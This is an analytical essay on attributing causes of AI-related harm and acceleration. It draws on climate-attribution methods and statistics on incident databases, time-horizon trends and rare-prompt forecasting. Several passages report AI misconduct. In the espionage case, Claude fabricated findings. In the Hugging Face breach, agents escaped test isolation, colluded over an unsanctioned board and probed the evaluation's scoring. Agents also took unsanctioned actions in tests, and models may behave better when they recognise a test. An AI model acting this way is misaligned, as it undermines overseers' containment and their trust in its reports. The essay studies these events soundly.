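He expects R&D compute to grow because faster researchers have more ideas to test, which gives the company an incentive to buy more compute. If so, part of the extra compute is an effect of AI. As with El Niño in the rainfall example, holding compute fixed estimates AI's direct effect, while letting it respond to AI estimates the total effect. The total effect is closer to what Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect, since a company that grows faster because of AI is dangerous whether or not the effect comes through compute. The direct effect is more useful to a regulator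 considering restricting R&D compute, as Tadepalli suggests.

The example also shows why effects that multiply are awkward for fingerprinting, which adds effects up. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles progress. Doubling labour alone raises progress to 1.46, which is 46% of the total gain. But with both doubled, removing the extra labour cuts progress from 2 to 1.37, so labour seems to account for 63%. Taking logarithms fixes this by turning multiplication into addition, and gives labour a share of 55%. Logarithms don't help if the causes interact in other ways. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain from better algorithms may come from a few changes that work best at large scale. If so, the benefit of those changes can't be separated from the benefit of the compute that makes them effective.

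Outsiders cannot see much of the evidence about causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

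Naam finds slower growth in real work inside AI companies, which seems to conflict with METR's conclusion, but both accounts could be right. His data come mainly from OpenAI and Google because, he writes, Anthropic has not released comparable detail. METR's claim is limited to well-specified tasks at one company, and Naam emphasises that automatic scoring selects for such tasks. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on coding problems but no faster on loosely defined research, the AECI could show a doubling while the feedback from AI to further AI progress remained weak. The best test of that feedback would be Anthropic's records of messy research work, kept over the same months as the AECI.

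### Whether coding gains are a fingerprint of reinforcement learning

The speed-up in 2024 was clearest in coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, as expected if reinforcement learning were the cause. This pattern counts as a fingerprint only if the rival causes don't also produce it.

The table gives rough predictions for four possible causes. These predictions did not come from a simulation, and other people might fill in the cells differently. A *base model* is a model that has finished its initial training on text but has not yet had reinforcement learning.

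| Cause | Coding and mathematics | Work that is hard to check | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Much faster | Little faster | No faster |
| More compute for initial training | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| AI helping researchers | Faster, especially where experiments are quick | Perhaps little faster | Probably faster |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Faster on familiar tests | No faster | Little faster |

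Progress in coding and mathematics speeds up in every row, so the first column of results can't identify the cause, just as surface temperatures alone can't show whether the Sun or greenhouse gases caused warming. The contrast between these fields and work that is hard to check is evidence against more compute for initial training, but it doesn't clearly separate the other three causes. The contrast is also hard to distinguish from the effect of new benchmarks, since most benchmarks need answers that a computer can score.

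Base models could help identify the cause of faster AI progress, as the stratosphere does for global warming. If base models kept improving at the old rate while finished models improved faster, that would support reinforcement learning as the cause and count against any cause that improves initial training. If progress in base models accelerated just as much, reinforcement learning could not be the main explanation. Companies have scores for their base models but seldom publish them, and a fair comparison would need tests that work on base models without further training.

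Timing is weaker evidence because the estimated bend in the ECI came five months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Companies might have been using reinforcement learning on coding problems before then, but an explanation is hard to test if its starting date can be moved to fit the data. Climate researchers avoid some of this problem because they can calculate a cause's pattern from physics before comparing it with the observations. The AI equivalent would be to write down the expected pattern, including the size of each effect, before testing the next group of models.

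Unlike climate scientists, AI companies can also intervene in the real system. They can train two copies of a base model, one with the usual amount of reinforcement learning and one with half, and measure how their performance differs on every kind of task. This would give them a measured fingerprint for at least one cause.

They could study AI's effect on research in a similar way, by randomly limiting some teams to an older model for a few weeks. Comparing the teams would give better evidence than asking staff how productive they feel. But the trial would miss effects that take months to appear, and teams with the older model might still benefit from the other teams' discoveries. It also wouldn't show how much a faster team speeds up the whole company when all the teams compete for the same chips.

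## Incident records and the causes of single events

Evidence about harm outside the laboratory comes mostly from incident records, because nobody can randomly withhold AI from criminals the way a company can randomly assign its teams to an older model. People use these records to argue that AI-related harm is becoming more common, or that AI caused a particular attack or accident.

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 incidents in it, including 279 added since the start of 2025. The database's editors tell researchers not to treat it as "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, also warn that the database records public allegations without a judgment on whether each one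 is true.

### What a count is made of

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use doubles in a year and the share of harms that reaches the database rises from 10% to 15%, the number of recorded harms triples even though each use is as safe as before. If the share stayed at 10%, the database would still miss most harms, but researchers could divide the growth in recorded harms by the growth in use to get the change in harms per use.

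The share of incidents that get recorded is unlikely to be stable, because the database depends on journalism and interest in AI has grown quickly. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, searched 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The proportion of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Yet their classifier found passages about actual harm in only seven reports, and a manual check confirmed real incidents in four.

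Companies have reasons not to report harm, so those four reports are not evidence that harm is rare. McGregor, who founded the database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it in a lawsuit.

The share of incidents that are reported can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with AI usage and finds that recorded incidents have fallen relative to use. It also suggests that journalists may be covering a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. That would produce the same result even if nothing had become safer.

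Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database's editors keep updating even the counts for past years. A company's total can also change without any new incident when editors merge two entries for the same company.

### Duplicates, composites and doubtful AI

Several news stories may describe one event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate records about AI agents and had 487 left after merging duplicates. Without merging, its count would have been 24% too high. The AI Incident Database also attaches later articles and lawsuits to the original incident, but its rules allow separate records for a hacking campaign and a notable attack within it.

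A single record can also represent thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 2025 records were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Another three records from that year described safety tests. The increase is sixfold if researchers count records and at least 5,000-fold if they count conversations, and neither figure shows whether a given conversation became more dangerous.

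Shares calculated from a database are no more reliable than totals. In the registry of agent incidents, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends on how many researchers publish their findings, so it doesn't measure how often a failing agent causes harm. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of accidents and attacks seen in the wild involved harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records of weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated. When Kumar and colleagues excluded records from the ten websites that supplied the most, the share rose from 24% to 40%.

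Whether AI was involved at all may be a guess. Editors of the AI Incident Database include an event if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without AI, and they usually have to judge this from public sources. Hoffmann notes that outsiders generally can't tell which model was involved. The editors' guide also warns against using unreliable detectors of AI-generated content.

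For example, suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 scam emails, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the emails that people wrote. It flags 80 emails correctly and 90 wrongly, so people wrote more than half of the emails it flags. If investigators start running the detector on every case, the recorded number of "AI-assisted" scams will jump even if scammers have changed nothing.

### The probability ratio

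Climate scientists faced similar problems in deciding whether global warming had caused a particular flood or heatwave. Tandon traces their methods to an article that the physicist Myles Allen wrote in January 2003, while the Thames was flooding near his home. A weather official had said on the radio that nobody could attribute that flood to past emissions. Allen asked whether such attribution would always be impossible or was only impossible at the time.

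The next year, Peter Stott, Allen and a colleague published the first formal study of this kind, on the European heatwave of 2003. They defined the event as a summer more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. They then ran a climate model thousands of times with human influence and thousands of times without it, and counted how often each set of runs crossed the threshold. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk.

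If P₁ is the probability of such an event with the cause present and P₀ is the probability without it, the two standard measures are

probability ratio = P₁ / P₀

attributable fraction = 1 − P₀ / P₁

A doubled risk is a probability ratio of 2 and an attributable fraction of 0.5.

The same calculation works for counts of rare incidents. Suppose a country records 10 serious intrusions in a year and would have expected 4 without AI. The ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, and the attributable fraction is 0.6. If the incidents are independent, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average rate. For a count of 10, the exact 95% interval for the average is 4.8 to 18.4. Dividing by the expected 4 gives an interval of 1.2 to 4.6 for the ratio.

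| Expected without AI | Ratio | 95% interval | Attributable fraction | Chance of 10 or more if AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.6 to 2.3 | 0.2 | 28% |

The ten incidents are the same in every row, so whether they count as evidence of an AI effect depends entirely on the expected number, which nobody observed. The table also treats that number as exact. If the 4 is the previous year's count, it has its own random error, and the interval for a ratio of 2.5 widens to 0.7 to 10.9. If one campaign hit several companies, the interval would be wider still, because those incidents aren't independent.

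*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests checking such results with an *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association. For a risk ratio RR, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), so a risk ratio of 2.5 gives an E-value of 4.4. To explain the whole result, a hidden factor would need to be associated with both AI use and intrusions by a risk ratio of at least 4.4 each.

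But a much smaller change in reporting would be enough. If the share of intrusions that victims report rose from 20% to 50%, that alone would produce a ratio of 2.5. A rise from 20% to 24% would bring the lower end of the interval down to 1.

### Estimating the expected number

An *interrupted time series* estimates the expected number by extending the old trend past the date when something changed. Researchers fit

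y = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures a sudden jump and d measures a change in slope.

Suppose a police force has two years of monthly fraud reports, scattered around a straight trend line with a standard deviation of 100. Reports then average 150 a month above the extended line. After one month, the gap is 1.4 standard errors. After six months, it is 2.4, which is significant at the 5% level if the months are independent.

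The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Fraud data often violate the second assumption. In October 2024, for instance, Britain began requiring banks to refund many people who were tricked into sending money to scammers, which gave victims another reason to report the fraud.

The method also needs a date for the change. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is an obvious candidate, but criminals adopted AI gradually and the models kept improving. An effect that builds up over three years produces a bend in the trend rather than a jump, and a bend could have many other causes.

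A *synthetic control* uses other places to estimate what would have happened. Researchers take places that did not experience the change and find the weighted average of them that best matches the affected place beforehand:

estimated effect = y₁ − (w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …)

Here y₁ is the later figure for the affected place, the other y's are the later figures for the comparison places, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1.

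Suppose country A used to have 100 frauds per 100,000 people, while B had 80 and C had 120. The average of B and C matches A, so it can serve as the synthetic control. If criminals then get AI only in A, and the figures become 150 in A, 90 in B and 130 in C, the synthetic control is 110 and the estimated effect is 40 extra frauds per 100,000 people.

This comparison fails because AI has spread almost everywhere. If AI had also added 30 frauds in B and C, the synthetic control would rise to 140 and the estimate would fall to 10, even though AI's effect in A was still 40. If AI had the same effect everywhere, the estimate would be zero. Crime also crosses borders, so a country that banned AI would still be exposed to attackers using it in other countries.

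A few comparison places can't provide strong evidence, even if they are good ones. Researchers usually test the result by repeating the analysis on each comparison place as if it were the affected one. With 19 comparison places, the affected place has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap by luck, so the p-value can't be lower than 5%.

No published study appears to use either method to estimate AI's effect on fraud or cyberattacks. The closest natural experiment is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in spring 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared software developers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Using a synthetic control, they also found that the use of tools for evading the ban rose. Evasion would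 also be a problem for a similar study of crime, since people who commit fraud are unlikely to obey a ban on chatbots.

Comparing languages might work better. Early models wrote some languages much worse than others, so researchers could test whether scam messages in each language increased as models learned to write it well. They would still have to show that the increase didn't come from scammers switching languages.

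### Why 0.6 is not the probability for one incident

An attributable fraction gives the smallest possible share of incidents that AI caused, so a fraction of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI has a 60% probability of having caused a particular intrusion. Suppose the numbers in the first row of the table are exactly right, so that there were 10 intrusions with AI and would have been 4 without it. If those 4 happened anyway, AI caused the other 6. But AI also helps defenders. If it prevented 2 of the original 4, it must have caused 8 of the 10 that occurred, and if it prevented all 4, it caused all 10.

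The probability that AI caused a particular incident also depends on the facts of the case. If an investigation finds that the intruder used a password bought from a former employee and no AI, that probability is close to zero, whatever the national statistics show.

Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, give the example of deaths from horse kicks in nineteenth-century Prussian cavalry units. Over 20 years, the number of deaths closely followed a Poisson distribution, as if each death were pure chance. But each involved a particular horse and man, and an officer could probably have named something that would have prevented it. The army could treat the deaths as random when planning, even though a dead soldier's family could reasonably ask what had caused his death.

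Multiplying damage by the attributable fraction can also go wrong. Tandon describes a study that put Hurricane Harvey's damage at $90 billion, estimated that climate change was responsible for about three-quarters of the rainfall risk, and so attributed $67 billion of the damage to it. Critics objected that this assumes no damage below the threshold used to define the event. Some of the study's researchers later urged caution about such calculations.

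Suppose a database includes only losses above $1 million, and AI raises one victim's loss from $0.9 million to $1.2 million. The incident would not have been counted without AI, so an analysis of counts attributes the whole $1.2 million to AI, even though AI added only $0.3 million.

### Taking the event as given

The *storyline* approach avoids some of these problems by starting from the actual event. Researchers identify the conditions that produced it, hold most of them fixed, change the suspected cause and work out how the event would have differed. For a heatwave, they might keep the observed wind patterns and simulate them in a cooler world. One such study, which Tandon describes, found that the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 would have been 2.5 to 4°C cooler without climate change.

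Storylines are particularly useful for unprecedented events, for which the probability ratio can be extremely unstable. After the record heat in the Pacific Northwest in 2021, one group estimated that climate change had made it at least 150 times more likely. Nicholas Leach and colleagues, who used weather forecasts to reproduce the event more closely, put the figure at 8 times. If a model gives an event zero probability both with and without the cause, the ratio is undefined.

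Pielke argues in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* that storylines don't identify causes. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a world without human influence would have had different weather, and Hurricane Dorian of 2019 would never have formed. In his view, simulating Dorian over a cooler ocean shows only how sensitive a model is to ocean temperature.

Pielke is right that such a simulation can't show whether a hurricane would have struck at all. But researchers can use it to estimate how much rain a storm like Dorian would have dropped over cooler water, which is a different causal question and often a useful one. Anyone reporting that estimate has to say which conditions the simulation held fixed.

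Another objection is that storylines produce false positives. An investigator who looks for AI's role in an attack will usually find some way in which it helped. Lloyd and Shepherd, who favour storylines, acknowledge the risk of telling "just-so stories". Leach says that probability ratios often produce false negatives instead, because errors in the climate models obscure a real influence.

The dispute has reached the courts in *Juliana v. United States*, where young people sued the US government over harm from climate change, including wildfires and thawing ground in Alaska. The government's expert, John Weyant, said that existing models could not separate climate's effect on any individual from the effects of other local factors. Lloyd and Shepherd (2021) reply in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* that this standard is far stricter than the one scientific assessments use.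 If researchers have established that warming thaws frozen ground across a region, they can apply that finding to a damaged road there.

One test for the cause of a single event is adapted from work on injuries caused by toxic substances. An investigator sets out a causal chain from the suspected cause to the harm, lists the other plausible explanations and looks for evidence that would distinguish them. The investigator then weighs all the relevant evidence and has to show that the harm was more probable with the cause than without it. This test protects well against explanations that are plausible but unsupported. Inferring the cause of a particular event from general effects is weaker for AI, though, because nobody has established how much AI raises the overall rate of intrusions.

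Researchers could also train a machine-learning model on past incidents and use it to predict the risk of each incident with and without AI, but climate research gives reason for caution. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) trained five kinds of model on California wildfires. All five predicted days of extreme fire growth about equally well, but on 42% of those days they gave conflicting results about whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk.

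Averages over many fires varied much less between models. The overall ratio ranged from 1.22 to 1.40, which corresponds to attributable fractions of 0.18 to 0.29. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results from several models and attributing groups of events instead of single ones. Otherwise, each side in a lawsuit could pick the model that suits it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

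In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Some security researchers doubted that AI had added much, and complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

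The 80 to 90% is the AI's share of the labour, not an attributable fraction. If the group would otherwise have used people to do the same work and reached the same targets, the AI caused none of the breaches, however much of the work it did. State-backed groups ran large spying campaigns long before they had AI agents, so P₀ for a campaign of this general kind is high and the probability ratio could be close to 1.

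A storyline takes the group, its aims and its staff as given. If the AI did 90% of the work, the same people working the same hours might have covered about 3 organisations without it, instead of 30. If the AI did 80%, they might have covered 6. These figures assume that the AI's share is measured in the hours people would have needed to do the same work, and that all of its work was useful. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up, which would make the AI's real contribution smaller.

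AI's contribution to the attacks depends on whether the group could have assigned more people. If it had plenty of trained staff, AI mainly saved it money, but if it was short of staff, AI allowed it to attack many organisations it would otherwise have left alone. Anthropic's logs record what the group asked Claude to do and how Claude responded, but not how many other people the group could have used.

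### The Hugging Face breach

Investigators can learn much more from the logs of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took the steps themselves. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A database would count all this as one incident. The 700 agents are not 700 independent observations of how models behave, because they were influencing each other.

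The agents were clearly a cause of the attack, but so was the test environment that failed to contain them. If removing either cause would have prevented the attack, each has an attributable fraction of 1, and the two fractions add up to 2. Attributable fractions therefore can't divide responsibility between the agents and the company that was testing them.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. This conclusion is less certain than METR's account of what the agents did. Logs record actions directly, but investigators have to infer motives from what the agents wrote, and a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its behaviour.

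Logs also don't show what would have happened under other conditions, such as without the message board. Investigators could find out by rerunning the agents against a sealed copy of the target. If an attack developed in 12 of 20 reruns with the board and 3 of 20 without it, the probability ratio would be 4, with a p-value of about 0.008.

What the reruns measure would depend on where they start. Leach and colleagues began some of their heatwave forecasts three days before the peak and others months earlier. The later forecasts closely reproduced the real event, as a storyline does, while the earlier ones gave results closer to an ordinary probability ratio. Reruns from just before the agents' first move against Hugging Face would test what the board changed in that attack, and reruns from the start of the evaluation would test how much the board raises the chance of any attack.

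Investigators can determine what caused an incident only if they have the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what people have published or submitted, while developers can collect detailed data about their own systems. If developers keep those data private, outsiders can't check their account of the causes. A draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers would have had developers send authorities the chain of events and a root cause analysis after a serious incident.

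Logs are also a biased sample of misuse. A company can find misuse in the logs of a model it hosts, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no logs with any developer. The best-documented incidents may therefore involve the most closely monitored models, which are not necessarily the most widely abused.

### Ten runs in 122

Estimating how often something happens still requires counts. In one set of tests, AISI recorded unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs. The rate is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. Unlike an incident database, this record has a known denominator, and evaluators examined every run, including those in which nothing went wrong.

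The 8.2% rate applies to the tasks, tools and safeguards in the tests. In ordinary use, many sessions may give an agent no opportunity or reason to exceed its instructions. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day and take unsanctioned actions only in sessions that resemble the tests. If 1 session in 10 resembles them, the test rate implies about 8,200 sessions a day with an unsanctioned action. If 1 in 1,000 does, it implies about 82. In this example, uncertainty about how common such sessions are changes the estimate by a factor of 100, while the interval from the tests spans a factor of only about 3.

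The rate of unsanctioned actions could also be higher in use than in the tests. Real sessions may last longer or give agents access to more systems, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Many unsanctioned actions would do no harm, so even an accurate rate in use wouldn't measure how often incidents occur.

A developer could estimate the rate in use more directly by reviewing a random sample of real sessions. If reviewers found no unsanctioned actions in 3,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 0.1%, or 1,000 of the million daily sessions, provided the reviewers would have recognised any such action.

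## Projections that depend on a chosen model

Researchers can review real sessions to see how often today's agents overstep their instructions. But to predict how often next year's models will do so, what a model will do across a billion prompts, or how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is, they have to extrapolate beyond the range of the available data, and the answer depends on the formula they use.

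*Sampling error* comes from which tasks, runs and people happen to be in the data. It leads to *parameter error*, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a formula, such as the slope of a line. The error bars around a fitted line cover both, but not *structural uncertainty*, the possibility that the formula has the wrong form.

Suppose nine AI models came out at three-month intervals over two years, and their time horizons doubled three times a year. The horizons scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Two years after the last model, the 95% band for a straight-line trend extends about 3-fold above and below the line. That looks precise, given that the horizon would have grown 64-fold over those two years.

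Adding a term in time squared allows the trend line to bend. Nine models give little information about the bend, and a bend of one standard error, which is far too small to detect, would raise or lower the two-year projection by a factor of 15. Measured in doublings, the standard error of the projection is five times as large as for the straight line. Testing the same nine models more thoroughly would reduce only the scatter that comes from testing, because some models really are better or worse than the trend.

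### Four curves through METR's data

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's time-horizon data, posted online in February 2026, found this problem in practice. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a trend to the horizons. The reanalysis did both in one statistical model, using item response theory, a method for comparing students who have answered different exam questions. The statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and combines them with the same S-shaped formula as the ECI. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes people, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. One standard deviation of this variation is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer, so a 10-minute task that is unusually hard for AI may be as difficult as an average 47-minute one.

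The reanalysis models ability as a trajectory over time, with a separate deviation for each AI model, and fits four possible trajectories. A straight line gives a constant doubling time. A quadratic and a power law both steepened when fitted to these data, so their doubling times shrink. The fourth curve levels off.

All four fitted about equally well. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 or 0), were all about 0.067. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points. (This score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a fitted model gives to each result when that result is left out.)

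The projections were very different. One threshold in the reanalysis was an 80% horizon of 125 years of human work, which the forecasting group AI Futures associates with automated coding. Giving equal weight to the two steepening curves, the expected date for reaching it is around April 2031. The straight line gives a date about 1.7 years later, and on the curve that levels off, AI almost never reaches the threshold.

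The near-tie is only limited evidence that the four trajectories are equally plausible, because the score mostly tests how well the statistical model fills gaps in past data. When one task result is left out, the same AI model's other results remain, and they determine its ability well enough to predict the missing result under any of the four trajectories. Leaving out all the later AI models would test the trajectories much better.

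A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The longer record has a kink that no single smooth curve fits well, so the extra data didn't help any of the four much.

The choice of trajectory therefore depends on prior beliefs, as stated in the reanalysis. AI coding tools chose the priors for its individual parameters. The newest model in its data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, had a longer time horizon. That is evidence against growth levelling off immediately, but it is also consistent with a plateau that starts in 2028.

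### Typical and marginal success

The reanalysis also found that an "80% time horizon" can mean two things. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the task length at which it completes 80% of all tasks, including unusually hard ones.

Suppose that among one-hour tasks, a model completes 95% of the easy third, 80% of the middle third and 20% of the hard third. Its typical success rate, on the middle third, is 80%, but its marginal rate, averaged over all the tasks, is 65%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because success on the easy ones can't exceed 100%. The tasks would have to be shorter for the model to complete 80% of them overall. At 50% success, the easy tasks raise the average as much as the hard ones lower it, so the two definitions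 agree.

At 80% success, the reanalysis found that typical horizons were roughly ten times as long as marginal ones, and more for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 48 seconds. Marginal success is the better measure of how often a model will complete whatever task of a given length comes up.

METR's researchers agreed with that but disputed the figures. The reanalysis had described METR's own estimate as roughly typical. The researchers replied that it is closer to marginal because METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, including hard ones, and the reanalysis's author accepted that it isn't the typical figure. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes.

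A statistician who works with METR built his own Bayesian model. Like METR, he calculated marginal success, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's published ones, mostly within the error bars. He thought the difference came from the tasks whose human times are only estimates. He recalled that these included about 25 of the 30 longest tasks. Errors in those estimates make tasks of the same recorded length look more varied than they are, and he had excluded these errors from his horizon calculation.

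The 5-minute figure is doubtful for another reason. If tasks of one length differed only in difficulty, and difficulty followed a bell curve with the 4.7-fold spread, the gap between typical and marginal could be at most about 3.7-fold. Something else in the statistical model must be widening it, perhaps variation in how sharply tasks separate strong models from weak ones.

The dispute matters most for judging what a model can do reliably today. It matters less for dates, because both definitions give parallel trends. With the two steepening curves, switching from the marginal to the typical definition makes the 125-year date only about 0.9 years earlier, which is less than the delay from switching to a straight line.

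### Rare behaviour across millions of prompts

Developers also have to extrapolate from small tests to large-scale use. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast harmful answers that never appeared in the tests.

These projections start from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it draws out the behaviour on a single try. A prompt that fails in testing may still work once in a million tries. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate this chance directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. They can therefore see which prompts came closest to producing a harmful answer, even if none did.

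Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The highest p to expect among n prompts then follows

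−ln p = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If p is the success rate, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 100,000 will work 1.7% of the time and the best of a billion 45% of the time. But if the scores follow a normal distribution that fits the same two results, the figures are 0.7% and 14%. Both assumptions fit the test data exactly, but their projections for a billion prompts differ by a factor of three.

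Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. This is an important advantage for a safety test, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

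The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of the forecasts were within tenfold, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the forecasts were more accurate for larger ones. When the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

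The method can mislead when the test contains none of the prompts that matter. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompts, in which case the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts that give no information about the trick. A deployment of 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one prompt that uses it.

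Attackers make this worse by looking for such tricks and sharing them, so real prompts won't come from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study that kind of shift, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked the assumed tail at that scale.

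### Multiplying the steps from capability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's behaviour wouldn't show how much harm would follow, because that depends on who tries to misuse the model and whether they succeed. Risk models break the path from capability to harm into steps and multiply them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this formula for cyberattacks:

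expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The projection starts with an estimate of each factor that determines total harm, for attackers with little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if AI reached a given benchmark score. Each estimate comes with a range, and a simulation draws values from the ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of total harm.

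*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies similar reasoning to epidemics started by one attacker or a very small group. In its scenario, an AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps plan an attack.

| | Baseline | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |

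The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk only about 7-fold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

The ranges are very wide, partly because multiplying probabilities compounds their errors. For example, a chain might have five steps, each with an estimated probability of about 20% that could be half or double the true value. The central estimate for the whole chain is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. The result is 32 times smaller if every step is at its lowest value and 32 times larger if every step is at its highest.

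The probability of such extremes depends on whether the errors are correlated. The table treats each factor of two as a 95% range, with errors normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

| Errors in the five steps | 95% range for the whole chain | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.007% to 0.15% | 4.7 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between steps | 0.002% to 0.47% | 15 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.001% to 1.0% | 32 |

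Independent errors partly cancel out, so a simulation that draws each step separately gives the narrowest range. But an expert who overrates AI at one step will probably overrate it at the others too, which makes the lower rows more realistic.

Success at different steps can also be correlated. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 50% at every step, and multiplying the averages gives 3.1%. But 29.5% of attackers complete all five steps, because those who pass the first are mostly from the 90% group. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps, so experts have to estimate these conditional probabilities, which is harder.

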